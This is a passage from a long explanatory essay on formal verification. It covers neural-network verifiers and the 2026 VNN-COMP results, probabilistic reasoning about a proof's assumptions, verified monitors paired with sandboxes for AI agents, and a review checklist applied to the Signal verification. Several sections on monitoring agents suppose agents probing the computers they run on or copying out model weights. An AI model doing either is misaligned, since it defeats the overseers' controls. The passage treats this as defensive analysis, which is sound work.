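| Clothing | 79.5% | 79.1% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 36.0% | 27.5% | 0.02% |

The middle column uses extra measurements of each network before deployment. If the networks run in double precision, allowing for rounding doesn't worsen either method's results. Murray's certifier takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per picture on a laptop, after a one-off calculation for each network. It certifies nothing for the manipulated networks, which is correct, but it also certifies nothing at half precision. The theory doesn't cover the specialised routines and low-precision chips that many deployed networks use, so Szász and colleagues' warning still applies to those networks.

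Another approach translates the network into C and checks it with tools built for ordinary programs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tried this on 912 tasks. In their basic configurations, CBMC was right on 371 tasks and wrong on 121, while ESBMC reached a verdict on only 162, all correctly. Jia and Rinard instead suggest restricting a network's numbers to multiples of a fixed step, so that rounding can remove the numerical error completely.

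### What the 2026 competition measured

Since 2020, researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. In 2026, 13 tools attempted up to 3,618 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers created over two months using Anthropic's Claude, came second, solving 3,108 with no incorrect results.

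The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but a network's size indicates little about what a tool proved about it. Some problems for the largest network allowed only a single pixel to change. The benchmark for transformers, the design behind today's large language models, uses networks of about 70,000 parameters.

Even moderately sized networks can be slow to verify. Before the competition, one of its organisers ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems about image classifiers that had been trained to be easy to certify. The tool failed to settle 2,994 of them within 1,000 seconds each.

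The competition also shows how hard it is to know whether a verifier is right. For most problems, nobody knows the answer in advance, so a false claim of robustness counts as correct unless some tool finds a counterexample. Some benchmarks therefore include problems with known answers, some of which have counterexamples that were deliberately well hidden. Eight of the 13 tools had at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94, and the winner had one. The organisers want each tool to eventually output a proof that a separate program can check, as Lean's kernel does for mathematics.

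Rounding also complicates the judging of verification competitions. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the required conditions by a small margin, so two tools could both count as right when one proved a property and the other refuted it. In 2026, the organisers ran each counterexample in a fixed software environment and let it overturn a proof only if it met every condition exactly. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict on borderline cases still depends on that environment. According to Murray, α,β-CROWN and several other leading tools assume exact arithmetic throughout.

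### Small distances and real changes

Even if somebody solved all these numerical problems, the theorem would still be about pictures within a distance ε, and distance is a poor measure of how pictures change in the world. If a picture of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, moves sideways by one pixel, every pixel changes by the maximum amount, but a person would hardly notice. A sticker on a road sign changes only some of the pixels, but by far more than ε.

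The distance also doesn't match what attackers are likely to do. An attacker who can slightly change every pixel from a camera could usually replace the whole picture. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) found few concrete security situations that call for the usual rules, and urged researchers either to model realistic attackers or to stop presenting the work as security research. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, describes the problem as a toy game that is useful for basic research because it is clear and difficult.

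A network that fails the test has a real defect, but one that passes may still fail in many ways that are more likely. Training for a larger ε also lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. In one 2026 benchmark, a network trained for changes of 2 steps on the 255-step colour scale classified 83.5% of ordinary pictures correctly, while the same design trained for 8 steps classified 57.2% correctly.

Some benchmarks use more meaningful changes, but the changes are either very small or depend on another model. In MetaRoom, a robot's camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a four-thousandth of a degree. Another benchmark covers a system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway, and it uses a second neural network to generate the camera pictures from the aircraft's position and heading. The proof then covers every picture that network can generate for the chosen range of positions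 and headings, but real cameras may produce others.

Proofs about networks that process text have a similar problem. The safeNLP benchmark includes a small network that detects when somebody asks a chatbot whether it is human. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proof covers a box around the lists for several rewordings. The proof does not cover rewordings whose lists fall outside the box, or the language model itself.

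Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position* that the word "guaranteed" can create a security risk, because users expect more from these certificates than they provide.

### From a label to an action

A self-driving car needs to know what an object is, where it is and how fast it is moving, and the car's brakes have to work. One VNN-COMP benchmark is based on YOLO, a widely used design for detecting objects. A network passes if, for every small change to the picture, at least one of its boxes still identifies the original object with enough confidence. The network could pass and still report ten objects that aren't there, and a car that brakes for those would be dangerous.

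A proof about perception can still support a larger safety argument if someone has also shown that the rest of the system is safe whenever the detector meets its specification. Without that, the proof only tells us about the detector, though it covers the detector's behavior more thoroughly than most tests would.

### Where the inputs mean something

Proofs about networks are more useful when the inputs are few and have a clear physical meaning. The ACAS Xu benchmark consists of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs, which describe the aircraft's situation rather than pixels in an image. An engineer can choose a range for each input, and verification can then determine whether any combination of values within those ranges makes the network give a particular piece of bad advice.

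The cersyve benchmark goes further and includes the controlled system in the proof. Let C be the set of states that a safety certificate accepts, and let next(s) be the state that follows s when the controller acts. The verifier has to prove two things:

- No state in C breaks the safety rules.
- If s is in C, then next(s) is in C.

A system that starts in C therefore stays safe, by the same step-by-step argument that applies to the /work folder guard. The nine control tasks have only two to six state variables, so the verifier can cover every permitted state instead of just the regions around a few examples.

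Proofs about neural networks can also help other software. For example, some databases use a network to predict where a record is stored, and a proven bound on the prediction error limits how far the database has to search. Counterexamples from an unsound verifier are still useful, because anyone can run the deployed network on them and see whether it fails.

For a controller, the main remaining assumption is usually that next(s) matches the real machine. In one benchmark about a small drone, next(s) is itself a neural network, trained to approximate how the drone moves. The proof doesn't cover a gust of wind or a damaged rotor unless that approximation includes it.

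## How much should a partial proof raise confidence in the whole system?

Anyone who deploys a verified monitor for an AI agent also depends on a specification, interface code, an operating system and the people who set it all up. To judge how much the proof adds, they have to combine their doubts about all of these. They can do this with probability theory, though most of the figures have to be guesses.

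### When the argument itself may be wrong

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | ¬A) · P(¬A)

Here P(X | A) is the probability of X given A, and ¬A means that A is false. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The second term is then one in a million, which is a thousand times the report's own estimate, so that estimate hardly affects the total.

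A security proof shows that a forbidden action X cannot happen if all of the proof's assumptions, A, are true. P(X | A) is therefore zero, and all the remaining risk comes from cases where at least one assumption is false.

Ord and colleagues divide the flaws in an argument into errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old rested on an inadequate theory, because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the error was in the model. The designers understood the physics but left out the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

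A proof checker catches errors of calculation, which are common. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results were flawed, mostly because of rounding and copying mistakes. The risk of error also grows with the length of an argument. One safety argument for a particle collider had around 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. The number of steps hardly matters when a machine checks the proof. But each added assumption also increases the risk of error, and the checker cannot test whether the assumptions are true.

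### Ten assumptions and one proof

Suppose an agent system's core has a 30% chance of containing an exploitable flaw. Ten other things, such as the interface code and the folder settings, also have to be right, and each has a 97% chance of being right. Assume for now that these are all independent and that any failure gives an attacker a way in.

Let A mean that all ten assumptions hold, and let X mean that the system has at least one exploitable weakness. Then P(A) = 0.97¹⁰, or about 0.737. P(X | ¬A) is 1, because a failed assumption is itself a weakness. Suppose that a proof cuts the core's risk from 30% to 1%. The formula gives:

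- Without the proof: 0.30 × 0.737 + 1 × 0.263 ≈ 0.48
- With the proof: 0.01 × 0.737 + 1 × 0.263 ≈ 0.27

The proof reduces the risk in the core by a factor of thirty, but it reduces the risk to the whole system by less than half. The benefit is smaller still if one of the assumptions is doubtful, for example because nobody has checked the folder for links.

| Assumptions | Chance of a weakness, core unproved | Chance of a weakness, core proved |
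|---|---|---|
| All ten 99% likely to hold | 37% | 10% |
| All ten 97% likely to hold | 48% | 27% |
| Nine 97% likely, one 50% likely | 73% | 62% |

In each row, the proof lowers the risk by 29 percentage points multiplied by P(A), so it helps most when the rest of the system is already sound. In the last row, it lowers the risk by 11 points. Checking the doubtful assumption, which might take an afternoon, would raise its probability from 50% to 97% and lower the risk by 25 points even without a proof. The proof would then lower the risk by a further 21 points instead of 11.

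### Assumptions that fail together

Treating the assumptions as independent is the least realistic part of this example. If each of the ten assumptions is 97% likely to hold, the chance that they all hold ranges from 70%, if no two ever fail together, to 97%, if they always fail together. With the proof in place, the chance of a weakness therefore ranges from 31% to 4%.

Assumptions about one system are often correlated because the same people made them. Suppose that seven in nine development teams are careful, and each of their assumptions has a 99% chance of holding. The other two teams are careless, and each of their assumptions has a 90% chance. The average is still 97%. If a reviewer finds a false assumption in a system without knowing which kind of team built it, the chance that the team was careless rises from 22% to 74%, and the chance that the other nine assumptions all hold falls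 from about 80% to 52%. Finding a false assumption should therefore lower confidence in the others, even after that assumption is fixed.

The core and the assumptions can also fail for the same reason. If the same misreading of a standard gets into both the code and the specification, the proof succeeds and the flaw remains. The 1% figure for a proved core therefore holds only if somebody has checked the specification well.

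### Attackers and percentages

These figures describe whether a weakness exists, not how often ordinary use would trigger it. Existence is usually what matters for security because, as Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* puts it, attackers need only one good bug, while defenders have to find them all. An attacker who cannot break the core will try the interface code next.

The share of verified code is a misleading measure of security because the unverified lines may have more faults than the rest. Suppose 9,900 lines of a 10,000-line program are proved. If exploitable faults were spread evenly, at one per thousand lines, the other 100 lines would contain 0.1 faults on average, and "99% verified" would be a fair summary. But if those 100 lines read outside messages and send commands to the operating system, and so have ten times as many faults per line, they would contain one fault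 on average. Assuming faults occur independently, the chance of at least one would be about 63%. The cryptographic library HACL* fits this pattern, since most of its reported faults were in a thin layer of interface code.

The percentage of code that is verified also depends on what counts as the system. The guarantee depends on the operating system, and counting that code would bring the percentage close to zero for most agent prototypes. That figure would be no more informative, because many lines of the operating system don't affect what the agent is allowed to do.

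### A channel that may be perfect

A more encouraging result comes from nuclear safety. The British power station Sizewell B has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The main one contains about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody thought it plausible to claim that it had no faults. Instead, the requirement was that it fail on no more than one in a thousand demands, the occasions when the reactor needs to shut down. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might have no design faults.

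It is tempting to multiply the failure rates of two such systems, but with two complex programs this is usually wrong. Some situations are hard for both, so if one program fails, the situation was probably a hard one and the other is more likely to fail too. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, show that multiplication does work if one of the two channels is "possibly perfect", meaning that it may be a channel that never fails, however long people use it. Let p be the chance that the conventional channel fails on a randomly selected demand, and let q be the chance that the simple channel is not perfect. Then:

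P(system fails on a random demand) ≤ p × q

The system fails only if both channels fail. A perfect channel never fails, so the system can fail only if the simple channel is imperfect. A cautious assumption is that an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the conventional one does. The chance of a system failure is then at most the chance that the conventional channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. Once p and q are known, these two events are independent, because the simple channel's imperfection is a permanent property, and learning whether it is imperfect doesn't change the chance that the conventional channel will fail on a particular demand.

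In practice, assessors have to estimate p and q, and their doubts about the two may be linked. If the conventional channel fails in testing, for example, they may wonder whether the developers of both channels misunderstood the requirements. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability C for faults common to both channels, and the bound becomes:

C + (1 − C) · p · q

With C = 10⁻⁵, p = 10⁻³ and q = 10⁻², values they consider plausible and conservative, the system fails on at most about 2 in 100,000 demands. Making the simple channel a hundred times less likely to be imperfect would only halve this figure, because C would remain.

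Perfection in this sense requires correct requirements as well as a valid proof. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor that met its requirement exactly triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to recover from a stall. The monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as implausible, and therefore as a sign that the system carrying the data had failed, but the stalled aircraft really was rolling that fast.

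### A verified monitor inside a sandbox

The same reasoning can apply to an AI agent, with the sandbox as the conventional channel and the verified monitor as the possibly perfect one. If the sandbox fails to stop one forbidden action in a hundred, and there is a 5% chance that the monitor is imperfect, then the probability that a forbidden action gets past both is at most 0.01 × 0.05, or one in 2,000. This figure depends on several conditions that agent systems often don't meet.

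Each channel must be able to stop the forbidden action on its own. A sandbox that restricts access to files cannot stop an approved mail tool from sending a report to the wrong person, so for that action p is 1 and the bound is 5%. If an agent can act without going through the monitor, only the sandbox can stop it.

The two channels also should not share a fault. If both depend on the same Linux kernel, a flaw such as Copy Fail could defeat them together. A 1% chance of such a flaw would raise the bound from 0.05% to about 1.05%.

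The most serious difficulty is that the result applies to randomly selected demands. Nobody designs a reactor's emergencies to exploit its protection system, but an attacker who finds a hole in a sandbox will use it every time. For that attacker, p is close to 1, so the bound goes back to 5%.

One could instead estimate the chance that the sandbox has any hole the attacker can find. If this were 30%, multiplying it by 5% would give 1.5%, which is valid only if the two faults are independent. The earlier argument for independence compared a permanent fact about one channel with a single event in the other. It no longer applies, because both figures now describe permanent facts and the same team may have caused both faults. Without independence, the chance of both faults could be as high as the smaller figure, 5%.

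A verified monitor may complement a sandbox or an AI agent better than a second AI model would. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn that agents trained on similar data probably have the same blind spots and may be vulnerable to the same malicious inputs. They prefer safeguards that fail for different reasons, such as human review, limits built into hardware, or formal verification.

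### Probabilities without data

An obvious objection is that nobody knows the probabilities. Murray and van Oorschot doubt that anyone can estimate the chance that a proof's assumptions match reality, and they consider such estimates problematic without a lot of data to test them against. Littlewood and Rushby themselves acknowledge that no one has experience assessing probabilities of imperfection. They hope to draw on the good record of aircraft software developed to the highest standards, but that record mostly concerns accidents rather than attacks.

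*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper about assessing risks from AI, answers a similar objection with the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The engineers who warned about the launch before the shuttle was lost had no large statistical trials either. Risk assessments often depend on rough and disputed expert judgements, and somebody has to decide on that basis when doing nothing is also a choice.

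This justifies using rough probabilities to make decisions, but not presenting them as measurements. If each assumption in the example were 90% likely to hold instead of 97%, the chance of a weakness after the proof would be 65% instead of 27%. Comparisons between options can be more robust. In the example, checking the doubtful assumption helped more than twice as much as the proof. That ratio stays the same whatever the chances of the other nine assumptions, as long as the failures are independent.

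### Where a proof puts the doubt

A reviewer can also use a proof to decide where to look. Herley and van Oorschot wrote, in a paper that Murray and van Oorschot later quoted, that the value of a formal guarantee is that it concentrates the remaining doubt on the assumptions. Klein makes a similar point in explaining the seL4 proof.

Suppose a reviewer learns that the imaginary system has a weakness. The chance that at least one of the ten assumptions has failed is 54% without the proof and 97% with it. With the proof, the reviewer can therefore spend nearly all the available time checking those assumptions. If this raises confidence in each assumption from 97% to 99%, the chance of a weakness falls from 27% to 10%, a reduction the proof alone could not have achieved.

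Other methods also depend on assumptions, though people rarely describe them that way. Murray and van Oorschot give the example of fuzzing a program while a tool watches for memory errors. Finding none guarantees safety only if the program never enters a state the fuzzer did not reach, which is almost certainly false for any substantial program. A proof's assumptions may at least be true, and reviewers can examine them one at a time.

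This advantage disappears if nobody writes down the assumptions, or if people stop looking because they see the word "verified". It is also smaller when the list is very long. The proofs about Signal's library rely on 26,000 trusted lines, which spread the doubt much more widely than ten questions do.

Supporters of formal verification also argue that a proof can remove a whole class of faults at once. Galois, a company that works on formal methods and so has an interest in the answer, contrasts this with endless patching. It reports that Mozilla, with help from AI models such as Claude Mythos, found and repaired 423 security flaws in Firefox in a single month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Attackers can use the same models, and fixing 423 flaws doesn't show how many are left. A proof that a component never writes outside its memory rules out such bugs in that component, provided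 the assumptions hold.

This is probably the best argument for proofs, and it gets stronger as bugs become easier to find. But Galois goes too far in calling the process of proving a system correct "the last patch you need". Verified systems have needed patches to their interface code and specifications, and Lean's runtime has needed one too. AI models that find bugs quickly will also find them in the unproved parts, which lowers the chance that each assumption holds under attack.

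### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, predicted that formal verification was bound to fail. In their view, mathematicians come to believe a theorem after colleagues have read the proof, explained it in their own words, generalised it and used it elsewhere, rather than by checking each step. Even then, a mistake can survive, as when Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. They argued that the verification of a program is too long and dull for anyone to read, so it can never earn this kind of trust.

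Thirty years later, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, replied with a comparison, already made in 1979, between proof checkers and compilers. Programmers trust good compilers although nobody reads the machine code they produce. Computers are also better than people at checking whether each step obeys a rule. De Millo and colleagues had insisted that a verifier would never report "VERIFIED" for a real-life program, but by 2009 researchers had verified an optimising compiler and parts of operating systems. In November 2026 the Lean community certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is far too long for a person to read, by running independent checkers on it. The critics of 1979 were wrong about whether people can trust a proof that nobody has read.

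Their argument works much better for specifications. Looking back in 2019, one of the three critics stressed this part of it, asking "Who proves that the specification is correct?" (Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*). The critics originally argued that because people's requirements are informal and programs are formal, the step from one to the other must be informal. Defenders of verification can accept this. Asperti and colleagues cite an early reply by Maurer, who held that a full argument for correctness has a formal step and an informal one, and that neither is valid without the other.

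The informal step is harder for ordinary software than for mathematics. Even in the 1970s, the French national railway's payroll program had to handle more than 3,000 pay rates, and a formal specification of them would be tedious to check. An agent's permissions may change as often as payroll rules. AI models can now redo a proof quickly after such a change, which answers much of the old complaint that altering one line can invalidate a verification. But somebody still has to decide whether the new rules are right.

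De Millo and colleagues also argued that comparing a program with its specification is informative only if the two were developed independently. In practice, developers change each after seeing the other. This objection matters more now that one AI model can write both. Moon and Varshney's information barrier partly addresses it by hiding the program from the model that writes the safety property.

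### The *Titanic* effect

De Millo and colleagues also warn in their 1979 paper that people who believe a system cannot fail tend to remove its backups, so when it does fail, the failure is massive and uncontrolled. They call this the *Titanic* effect. Their example is Euclid, a programming language designed for verification. Its designers made no special provision for handling errors that occur while a program runs, because they expected all Euclid programs to be verified.

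The imaginary agent system shows how this could happen. Suppose it also has a sandbox with a 50% chance of containing an attacker who gets in. Without a proof, the chance of a weakness that the sandbox doesn't contain is half of 48%, or 24%. The proof cuts this to 13.5%. But if the owner removes the sandbox because of the proof, the chance rises to 27%, which is higher than the 24% with the sandbox and no proof.

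This is a reason to keep backups alongside proofs, and the people who verify agent frameworks seem to understand it. Moon and Varshney, for example, recommend a sandbox in addition to their proof. The risk is greater among people further from the research, such as a manager who may read "guaranteed" and remove a safeguard that costs money and slows the agent down.

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer made a more fundamental objection in *Program verification*. He argued that deduction can prove things about an algorithm, which is a logical structure, but cannot guarantee the physical effects of a running program. Verification therefore could not be a completely reliable way to guarantee how programs perform, even in theory. A critical letter, printed under the heading *Editorial Process Verification*, replied that Fetzer had misrepresented the goal of verification, which was never to provide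 an absolute guarantee.

Both sides can be right. Fetzer's distinction is essentially the one Murray and van Oorschot later drew between deductive and empirical claims. It rules out certainty about a deployed system but still allows the chance of a weakness to fall from 48% to 27%. The objection matters most when people use a proof to claim certainty, as some proposals for AI safety come close to doing.

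### Guarantees for AI safety

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues propose building AI safety on guarantees of this kind. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the testing library Hypothesis, writes in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the plan needs a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves the AI system is safe according to both.

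Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and wants it in a portfolio of methods, but has several objections to relying on it. One is that even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle, and a proof that treats its rounded numbers as exact may be irrelevant. This is a strong objection to proofs about the model itself, but it doesn't affect a proof about a monitor that holds whatever the model requests.

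The objection that a world model merely moves the problem applies more widely, but it is stronger when the property involves more of the world. Hatfield-Dodds discusses a proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro that DNA-making machines should have to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. That would need a model of human biology far beyond present knowledge. A machine that refuses every sequence on a fixed list needs a model of little more than its own controls, though it offers no protection against a dangerous sequence missing from the list. In Ord and colleagues' formula, P(A), the probability that the argument is sound, can be fairly high for the narrow property, but nobody has good grounds for any figure for the broad one.

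Hatfield-Dodds also considers using AI to write verified software instead of building generally capable AI. Ordinary programs are unlikely to match machine learning at what it does best, and anyone can turn an AI tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answer. These objections seem right, but they apply to replacing agents with verified tools, not to verifying a monitor, which is useful because people are going to run agents.

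Gekker and colleagues make the case for verifying narrow properties in an agenda that draws on more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and research. The agenda ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance among the priorities for AI security, but not among the ten most cost-effective. One author co-founded a company whose products closely fit this recommendation. The paper discloses this, and independent reviewers looked for signs of bias.

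The agenda argues that people will be able to watch only a small part of what numerous, fast-moving agents do, and that some agents may look for weaknesses in the computers they run on. Limits that work without a person watching will therefore be necessary. This supports automatic enforcement in general. A proof adds confidence that the enforcement also works in untested situations, which matters more when the agent itself may be searching for them.

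Gekker and colleagues accept that verification cannot remove every risk, but they expect that securing just the parts people can define formally would substantially reduce an agent's opportunities to exploit the system. That depends on which weaknesses remain. If an agent can easily find one of them, fixing the others may only delay it. They also want secure systems not to get in the way of legitimate work, since organisations will otherwise avoid them.

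One of its suggested projects is a verified limit on how much data an agent can send out of a network. The specification is short, and the model of the world mainly has to cover the network's connections. With a limit of one gigabyte a day, copying a terabyte of model weights over the network would take about a thousand days, giving people time to notice. The limit would not stop an agent from sending out a password, which takes only a few bytes.

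## How should a reviewer assess a prototype that claims formal guarantees?

A proof narrows down what still has to be checked, and how much of that someone can check depends on their time and access. A paper reviewer has the paper and perhaps a day. Some conferences also appoint artifact evaluators, who get the code and check that it does what the paper describes. A prospective user may know nothing about proofs, but can check whether the proof's assumptions hold for the folders, links and passwords on their own computer.

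A sensible review starts with the steps that need only the paper, because they take little time. Rebuilding the proof is of little use if the theorem is about something other than the claimed guarantee.

| Step | Who can do it | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the exact theorem and compare it with the abstract | Paper reviewer | The paper promises more than it proves |
| 2. Fix the level of the claim | Paper reviewer | Evidence about a design is standing in for evidence about a program or a deployment |
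| 3. List every assumption and who must ensure it | Paper reviewer, then user | Nobody is looking after something the guarantee needs |
| 4. Rebuild the proofs and look for unproved steps and added axioms | Artifact evaluator | There may be no proof |
| 5. Check that the proved code is the code that runs | Artifact evaluator, user | The theorem is about a different program |
| 6. Break the code on purpose | Artifact evaluator | The specification doesn't cover what broke |
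| 7. Test the interface code | Artifact evaluator, user | The theorem is true, but the system can still do what the policy forbids |
| 8. Attack the whole system | User, or testers the user hires | An assumption is false or missing from the list |
| 9. Compare with a simpler unverified design | Artifact evaluator, user | The proof may not be worth its cost |
| 10. List missing features | Paper reviewer, user | People will add unproved code or use something else |

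In November 2026, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's verification of Signal's library, libsignal. That verification is a good case to try this on. AI agents wrote the proofs, but libsignal is conventional cryptographic code, so the result is not evidence that anybody can verify an AI agent.

According to Libnanews, the proofs cover two parts of the protocol that protects Signal's messages. PQXDH lets two people agree on a secret even if one is offline, because that person has already left the necessary keys on a server. The Triple Ratchet then keeps changing the keys. Someone who steals the current keys should not be able to read earlier messages, and should lose access to later ones once the phones have exchanged fresh keys, unless the thief still has access to the phone. The proofs address confidentiality, authentication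 and protection after certain thefts of this kind.

### From the abstract to the theorem

The main theorem has a name in the proof files, and a reviewer should look for it there, or in an appendix that prints it, because the introduction of a paper contains only a translation. Most theorems of this kind have the form

H₁ ∧ H₂ ∧ … ∧ Hₙ → P

where each H is an assumption and P is the property. The reviewer can write this out as a single plain sentence, with every H in it, and put it next to the abstract. If a word in the abstract has no counterpart in the sentence, the proof doesn't support that part of the abstract. For the guard of the /work folder, the word "files" has no counterpart, because the theorem is about strings.

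*PerMIT* (2026), a prototype that protects the long-term memory of AI agents, shows why the comparison is worth making even when a paper is careful. Its title mentions both "machine-checked integrity theorems" and "scalable community trust". The theorems checked in Lean cover only a single user. The protocol that connects several users and the paper's probability bounds have no machine-checked proofs. An appendix explains this clearly, but someone who read only the title might reasonably think Lean had checked the community part too.

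For Signal, the gap between what was proved and what was claimed was mostly in the press. Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs that Signal's encryption code meets its security* (2026) had an accurate headline because it mentioned both the code and the specifications. ETV Bharat announced a breakthrough that "proved Signal and WhatsApp's encryption works". WhatsApp uses the same protocol, but a theorem about one compiled copy of libsignal covers WhatsApp only if WhatsApp runs the same code. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* took the result to mean that "Signal is safe", although it later warns that such a proof probably wouldn't catch malicious code added to the app to copy messages.

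A reviewer can determine the level of a claim by asking what kind of thing P describes. If P describes the states of an abstract machine, the claim is model-level, however much code accompanies the paper. The Signal result is an unusually deep code-level claim. Tom's Hardware reports that about 1.2 million lines of Lean concern the reasoning behind the protocol, and another 5.3 million connect that reasoning to the individual instructions of the compiled program. Without those 5.3 million lines, the result would be about a design. Neither part makes it a system-level claim, and UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that the work did not cover the whole Signal app.

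### Who has to make each assumption true?

Authors often list assumptions without naming anyone who could check them. Murray and van Oorschot observe that when nobody has written the assumptions down, even experts may be unable to check them, or may not see it as their responsibility. A second column helps with this. For Signal, the list might begin like this:

| What has to be true | Who can check or ensure it |
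|---|---|
| The formal security properties express what users need | Cryptographers who read the specification |
| The description of the processor and of Linux is right | Anybody who tests it against real machines |
| The low-level cryptographic code does what the proof assumes | The developers of that code, with tests or further proofs |
| Nobody can solve the mathematical problems behind the cryptography | Nobody, though years of failed attacks help |
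| The phone runs the code that DeepMind verified | Signal, when it builds the app |
| Nobody else controls the phone | The user |

The first two rows of the table account for the roughly 26,000 trusted lines. They are only 0.4% as long as the proofs, but reading them once at 200 lines an hour would take 130 hours. A paper reviewer can't do that, but several outside experts could divide the work, and this would probably be the most useful check on the result.

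DeepMind's team seems to have seen the problem the same way. Tom's Hardware quotes the paper's conclusion that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove", and most of the team's effort went into the specifications. AI models helped to write them, and human experts reviewed every one, according to the announcement quoted in Schneier's *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026). Chaudhuri told Wired that the researchers don't want AI to write both the goals and the proofs, which would be like letting it set its own exams (Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*). However, the agents also audited the finished work and picked out the 1% of it that needed a second look from a person. If these agents share a misunderstanding with the agents that wrote the specifications, the lines affected by it may not be in that 1%.

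The third row of the table concerns low-level cryptographic components, which the proofs represent by contracts, or statements of what a component returns. The rest of the proof can then use the contract without covering the component's internals. This is a normal way to divide up a large proof, but faults do occur inside such components. One of the libcrux faults that Kobeissi describes, a byte-order error, caused decryption failures in Signal's own post-quantum ratchet. A proof that relies on contracts would probably not catch a fault of that kind.

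The term "post-quantum" can also hide an assumption. Libnanews points out that PQXDH's published specification separates secrecy, which should survive quantum computers, from mutual authentication, which still depends on a classical assumption. This offers some reassurance to a user who worries that someone will record messages now and decrypt them in twenty years, but less to a user who worries about impersonation by someone with a working quantum computer.

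### Rebuilding the proofs

An artifact evaluator should start from a clean machine, delete any compiled files that came with the download, install the exact tool versions the authors used and run the build. The serious problems are in builds that succeed, whereas a build that fails because a library has moved is a nuisance the authors can usually fix in a day.

For a Lean project, the command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom the theorem depends on. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains how to read the list. Lean's mathematical library rests on three standard axioms, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. Any other axiom on the list is something the authors assumed instead of proving. Lean also lets authors write `sorry` in place of a proof and then build on the unproved statement. The command reveals this too, even if the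 `sorry` is in a file the reviewer hasn't opened.

A subtler shortcut is `native_decide`, which runs a compiled program and accepts its answer without having Lean's kernel check it. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) uses it for a calculation that took about 478,000 hours of processor time. The paper warns that Lean finds the compiled program by name and doesn't check that it was compiled from the current definitions. The researchers built a small example with a program left over from an older definition, and Lean accepted a proof of "false".

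The researchers could not repeat the whole calculation by a safer method, so they rechecked a sample. They used a hash of each batch's name to select 744 batches, about 1% of the total, and rechecked 382 of those with a slower tool that doesn't use the compiled library. Most of the 382 were small, so the largest calculations were checked least. A reviewer with a limited budget could also check a sample, but should choose it independently of the researchers.

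Existing tools can do part of this work. One on Reservoir, Lean's package index, rejects any axiom beyond the standard three and suspicious patterns in the source, such as local notation, which can change what a familiar symbol means. Rechecking the proof with a different program is also worthwhile, since proof tools have faults. While building checkers for the answers of automatic solvers, Philipp found defects in three existing proof checkers and five solvers, including the widely used z3, that could make them accept something false.

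When AI agents write the proofs, the agent that did the work should not also report on it. In Philipp's set-up, a separate agent reruns every check from a clean state and compares the compiled programs bit for bit with the first agent's versions.

DeepMind has published its files on GitHub, so outsiders can carry out this step for Signal. Until publication, the files for *PerMIT* are available only on request, so most readers have to take the existence of the proofs on trust. The length of Signal's proofs isn't a measure of their quality. The description attached to the announcement gives over three million lines and the text gives over six million, but the difference doesn't affect what the theorems cover.

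### Is it the same program?

Ideally, a proof includes the program it verifies. *SafeJIT* (2026) verifies a just-in-time compiler, a program that turns other code into machine code while it runs. The proof files contain an exact copy of the compiled program, so a reviewer can compare its bytes with those of the file on disk. If they differ, the theorem does not cover the file on disk.

Most agent prototypes are further from this ideal because somebody wrote the formal model by hand after reading the code, so the evaluator has to compare the two. The instructions in *AutoAssumption* (2026) for turning code into formal definitions also work well as a checklist. The first step is to confirm that the code is the version that ran in the experiments. Every line of the program's logic must have a definition, and no definition may add behaviour that the code lacks. Branches, indexing, rounding, ties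 and boundary cases all have to match. This is tedious, but a programmer who has never used a proof assistant could do much of it.

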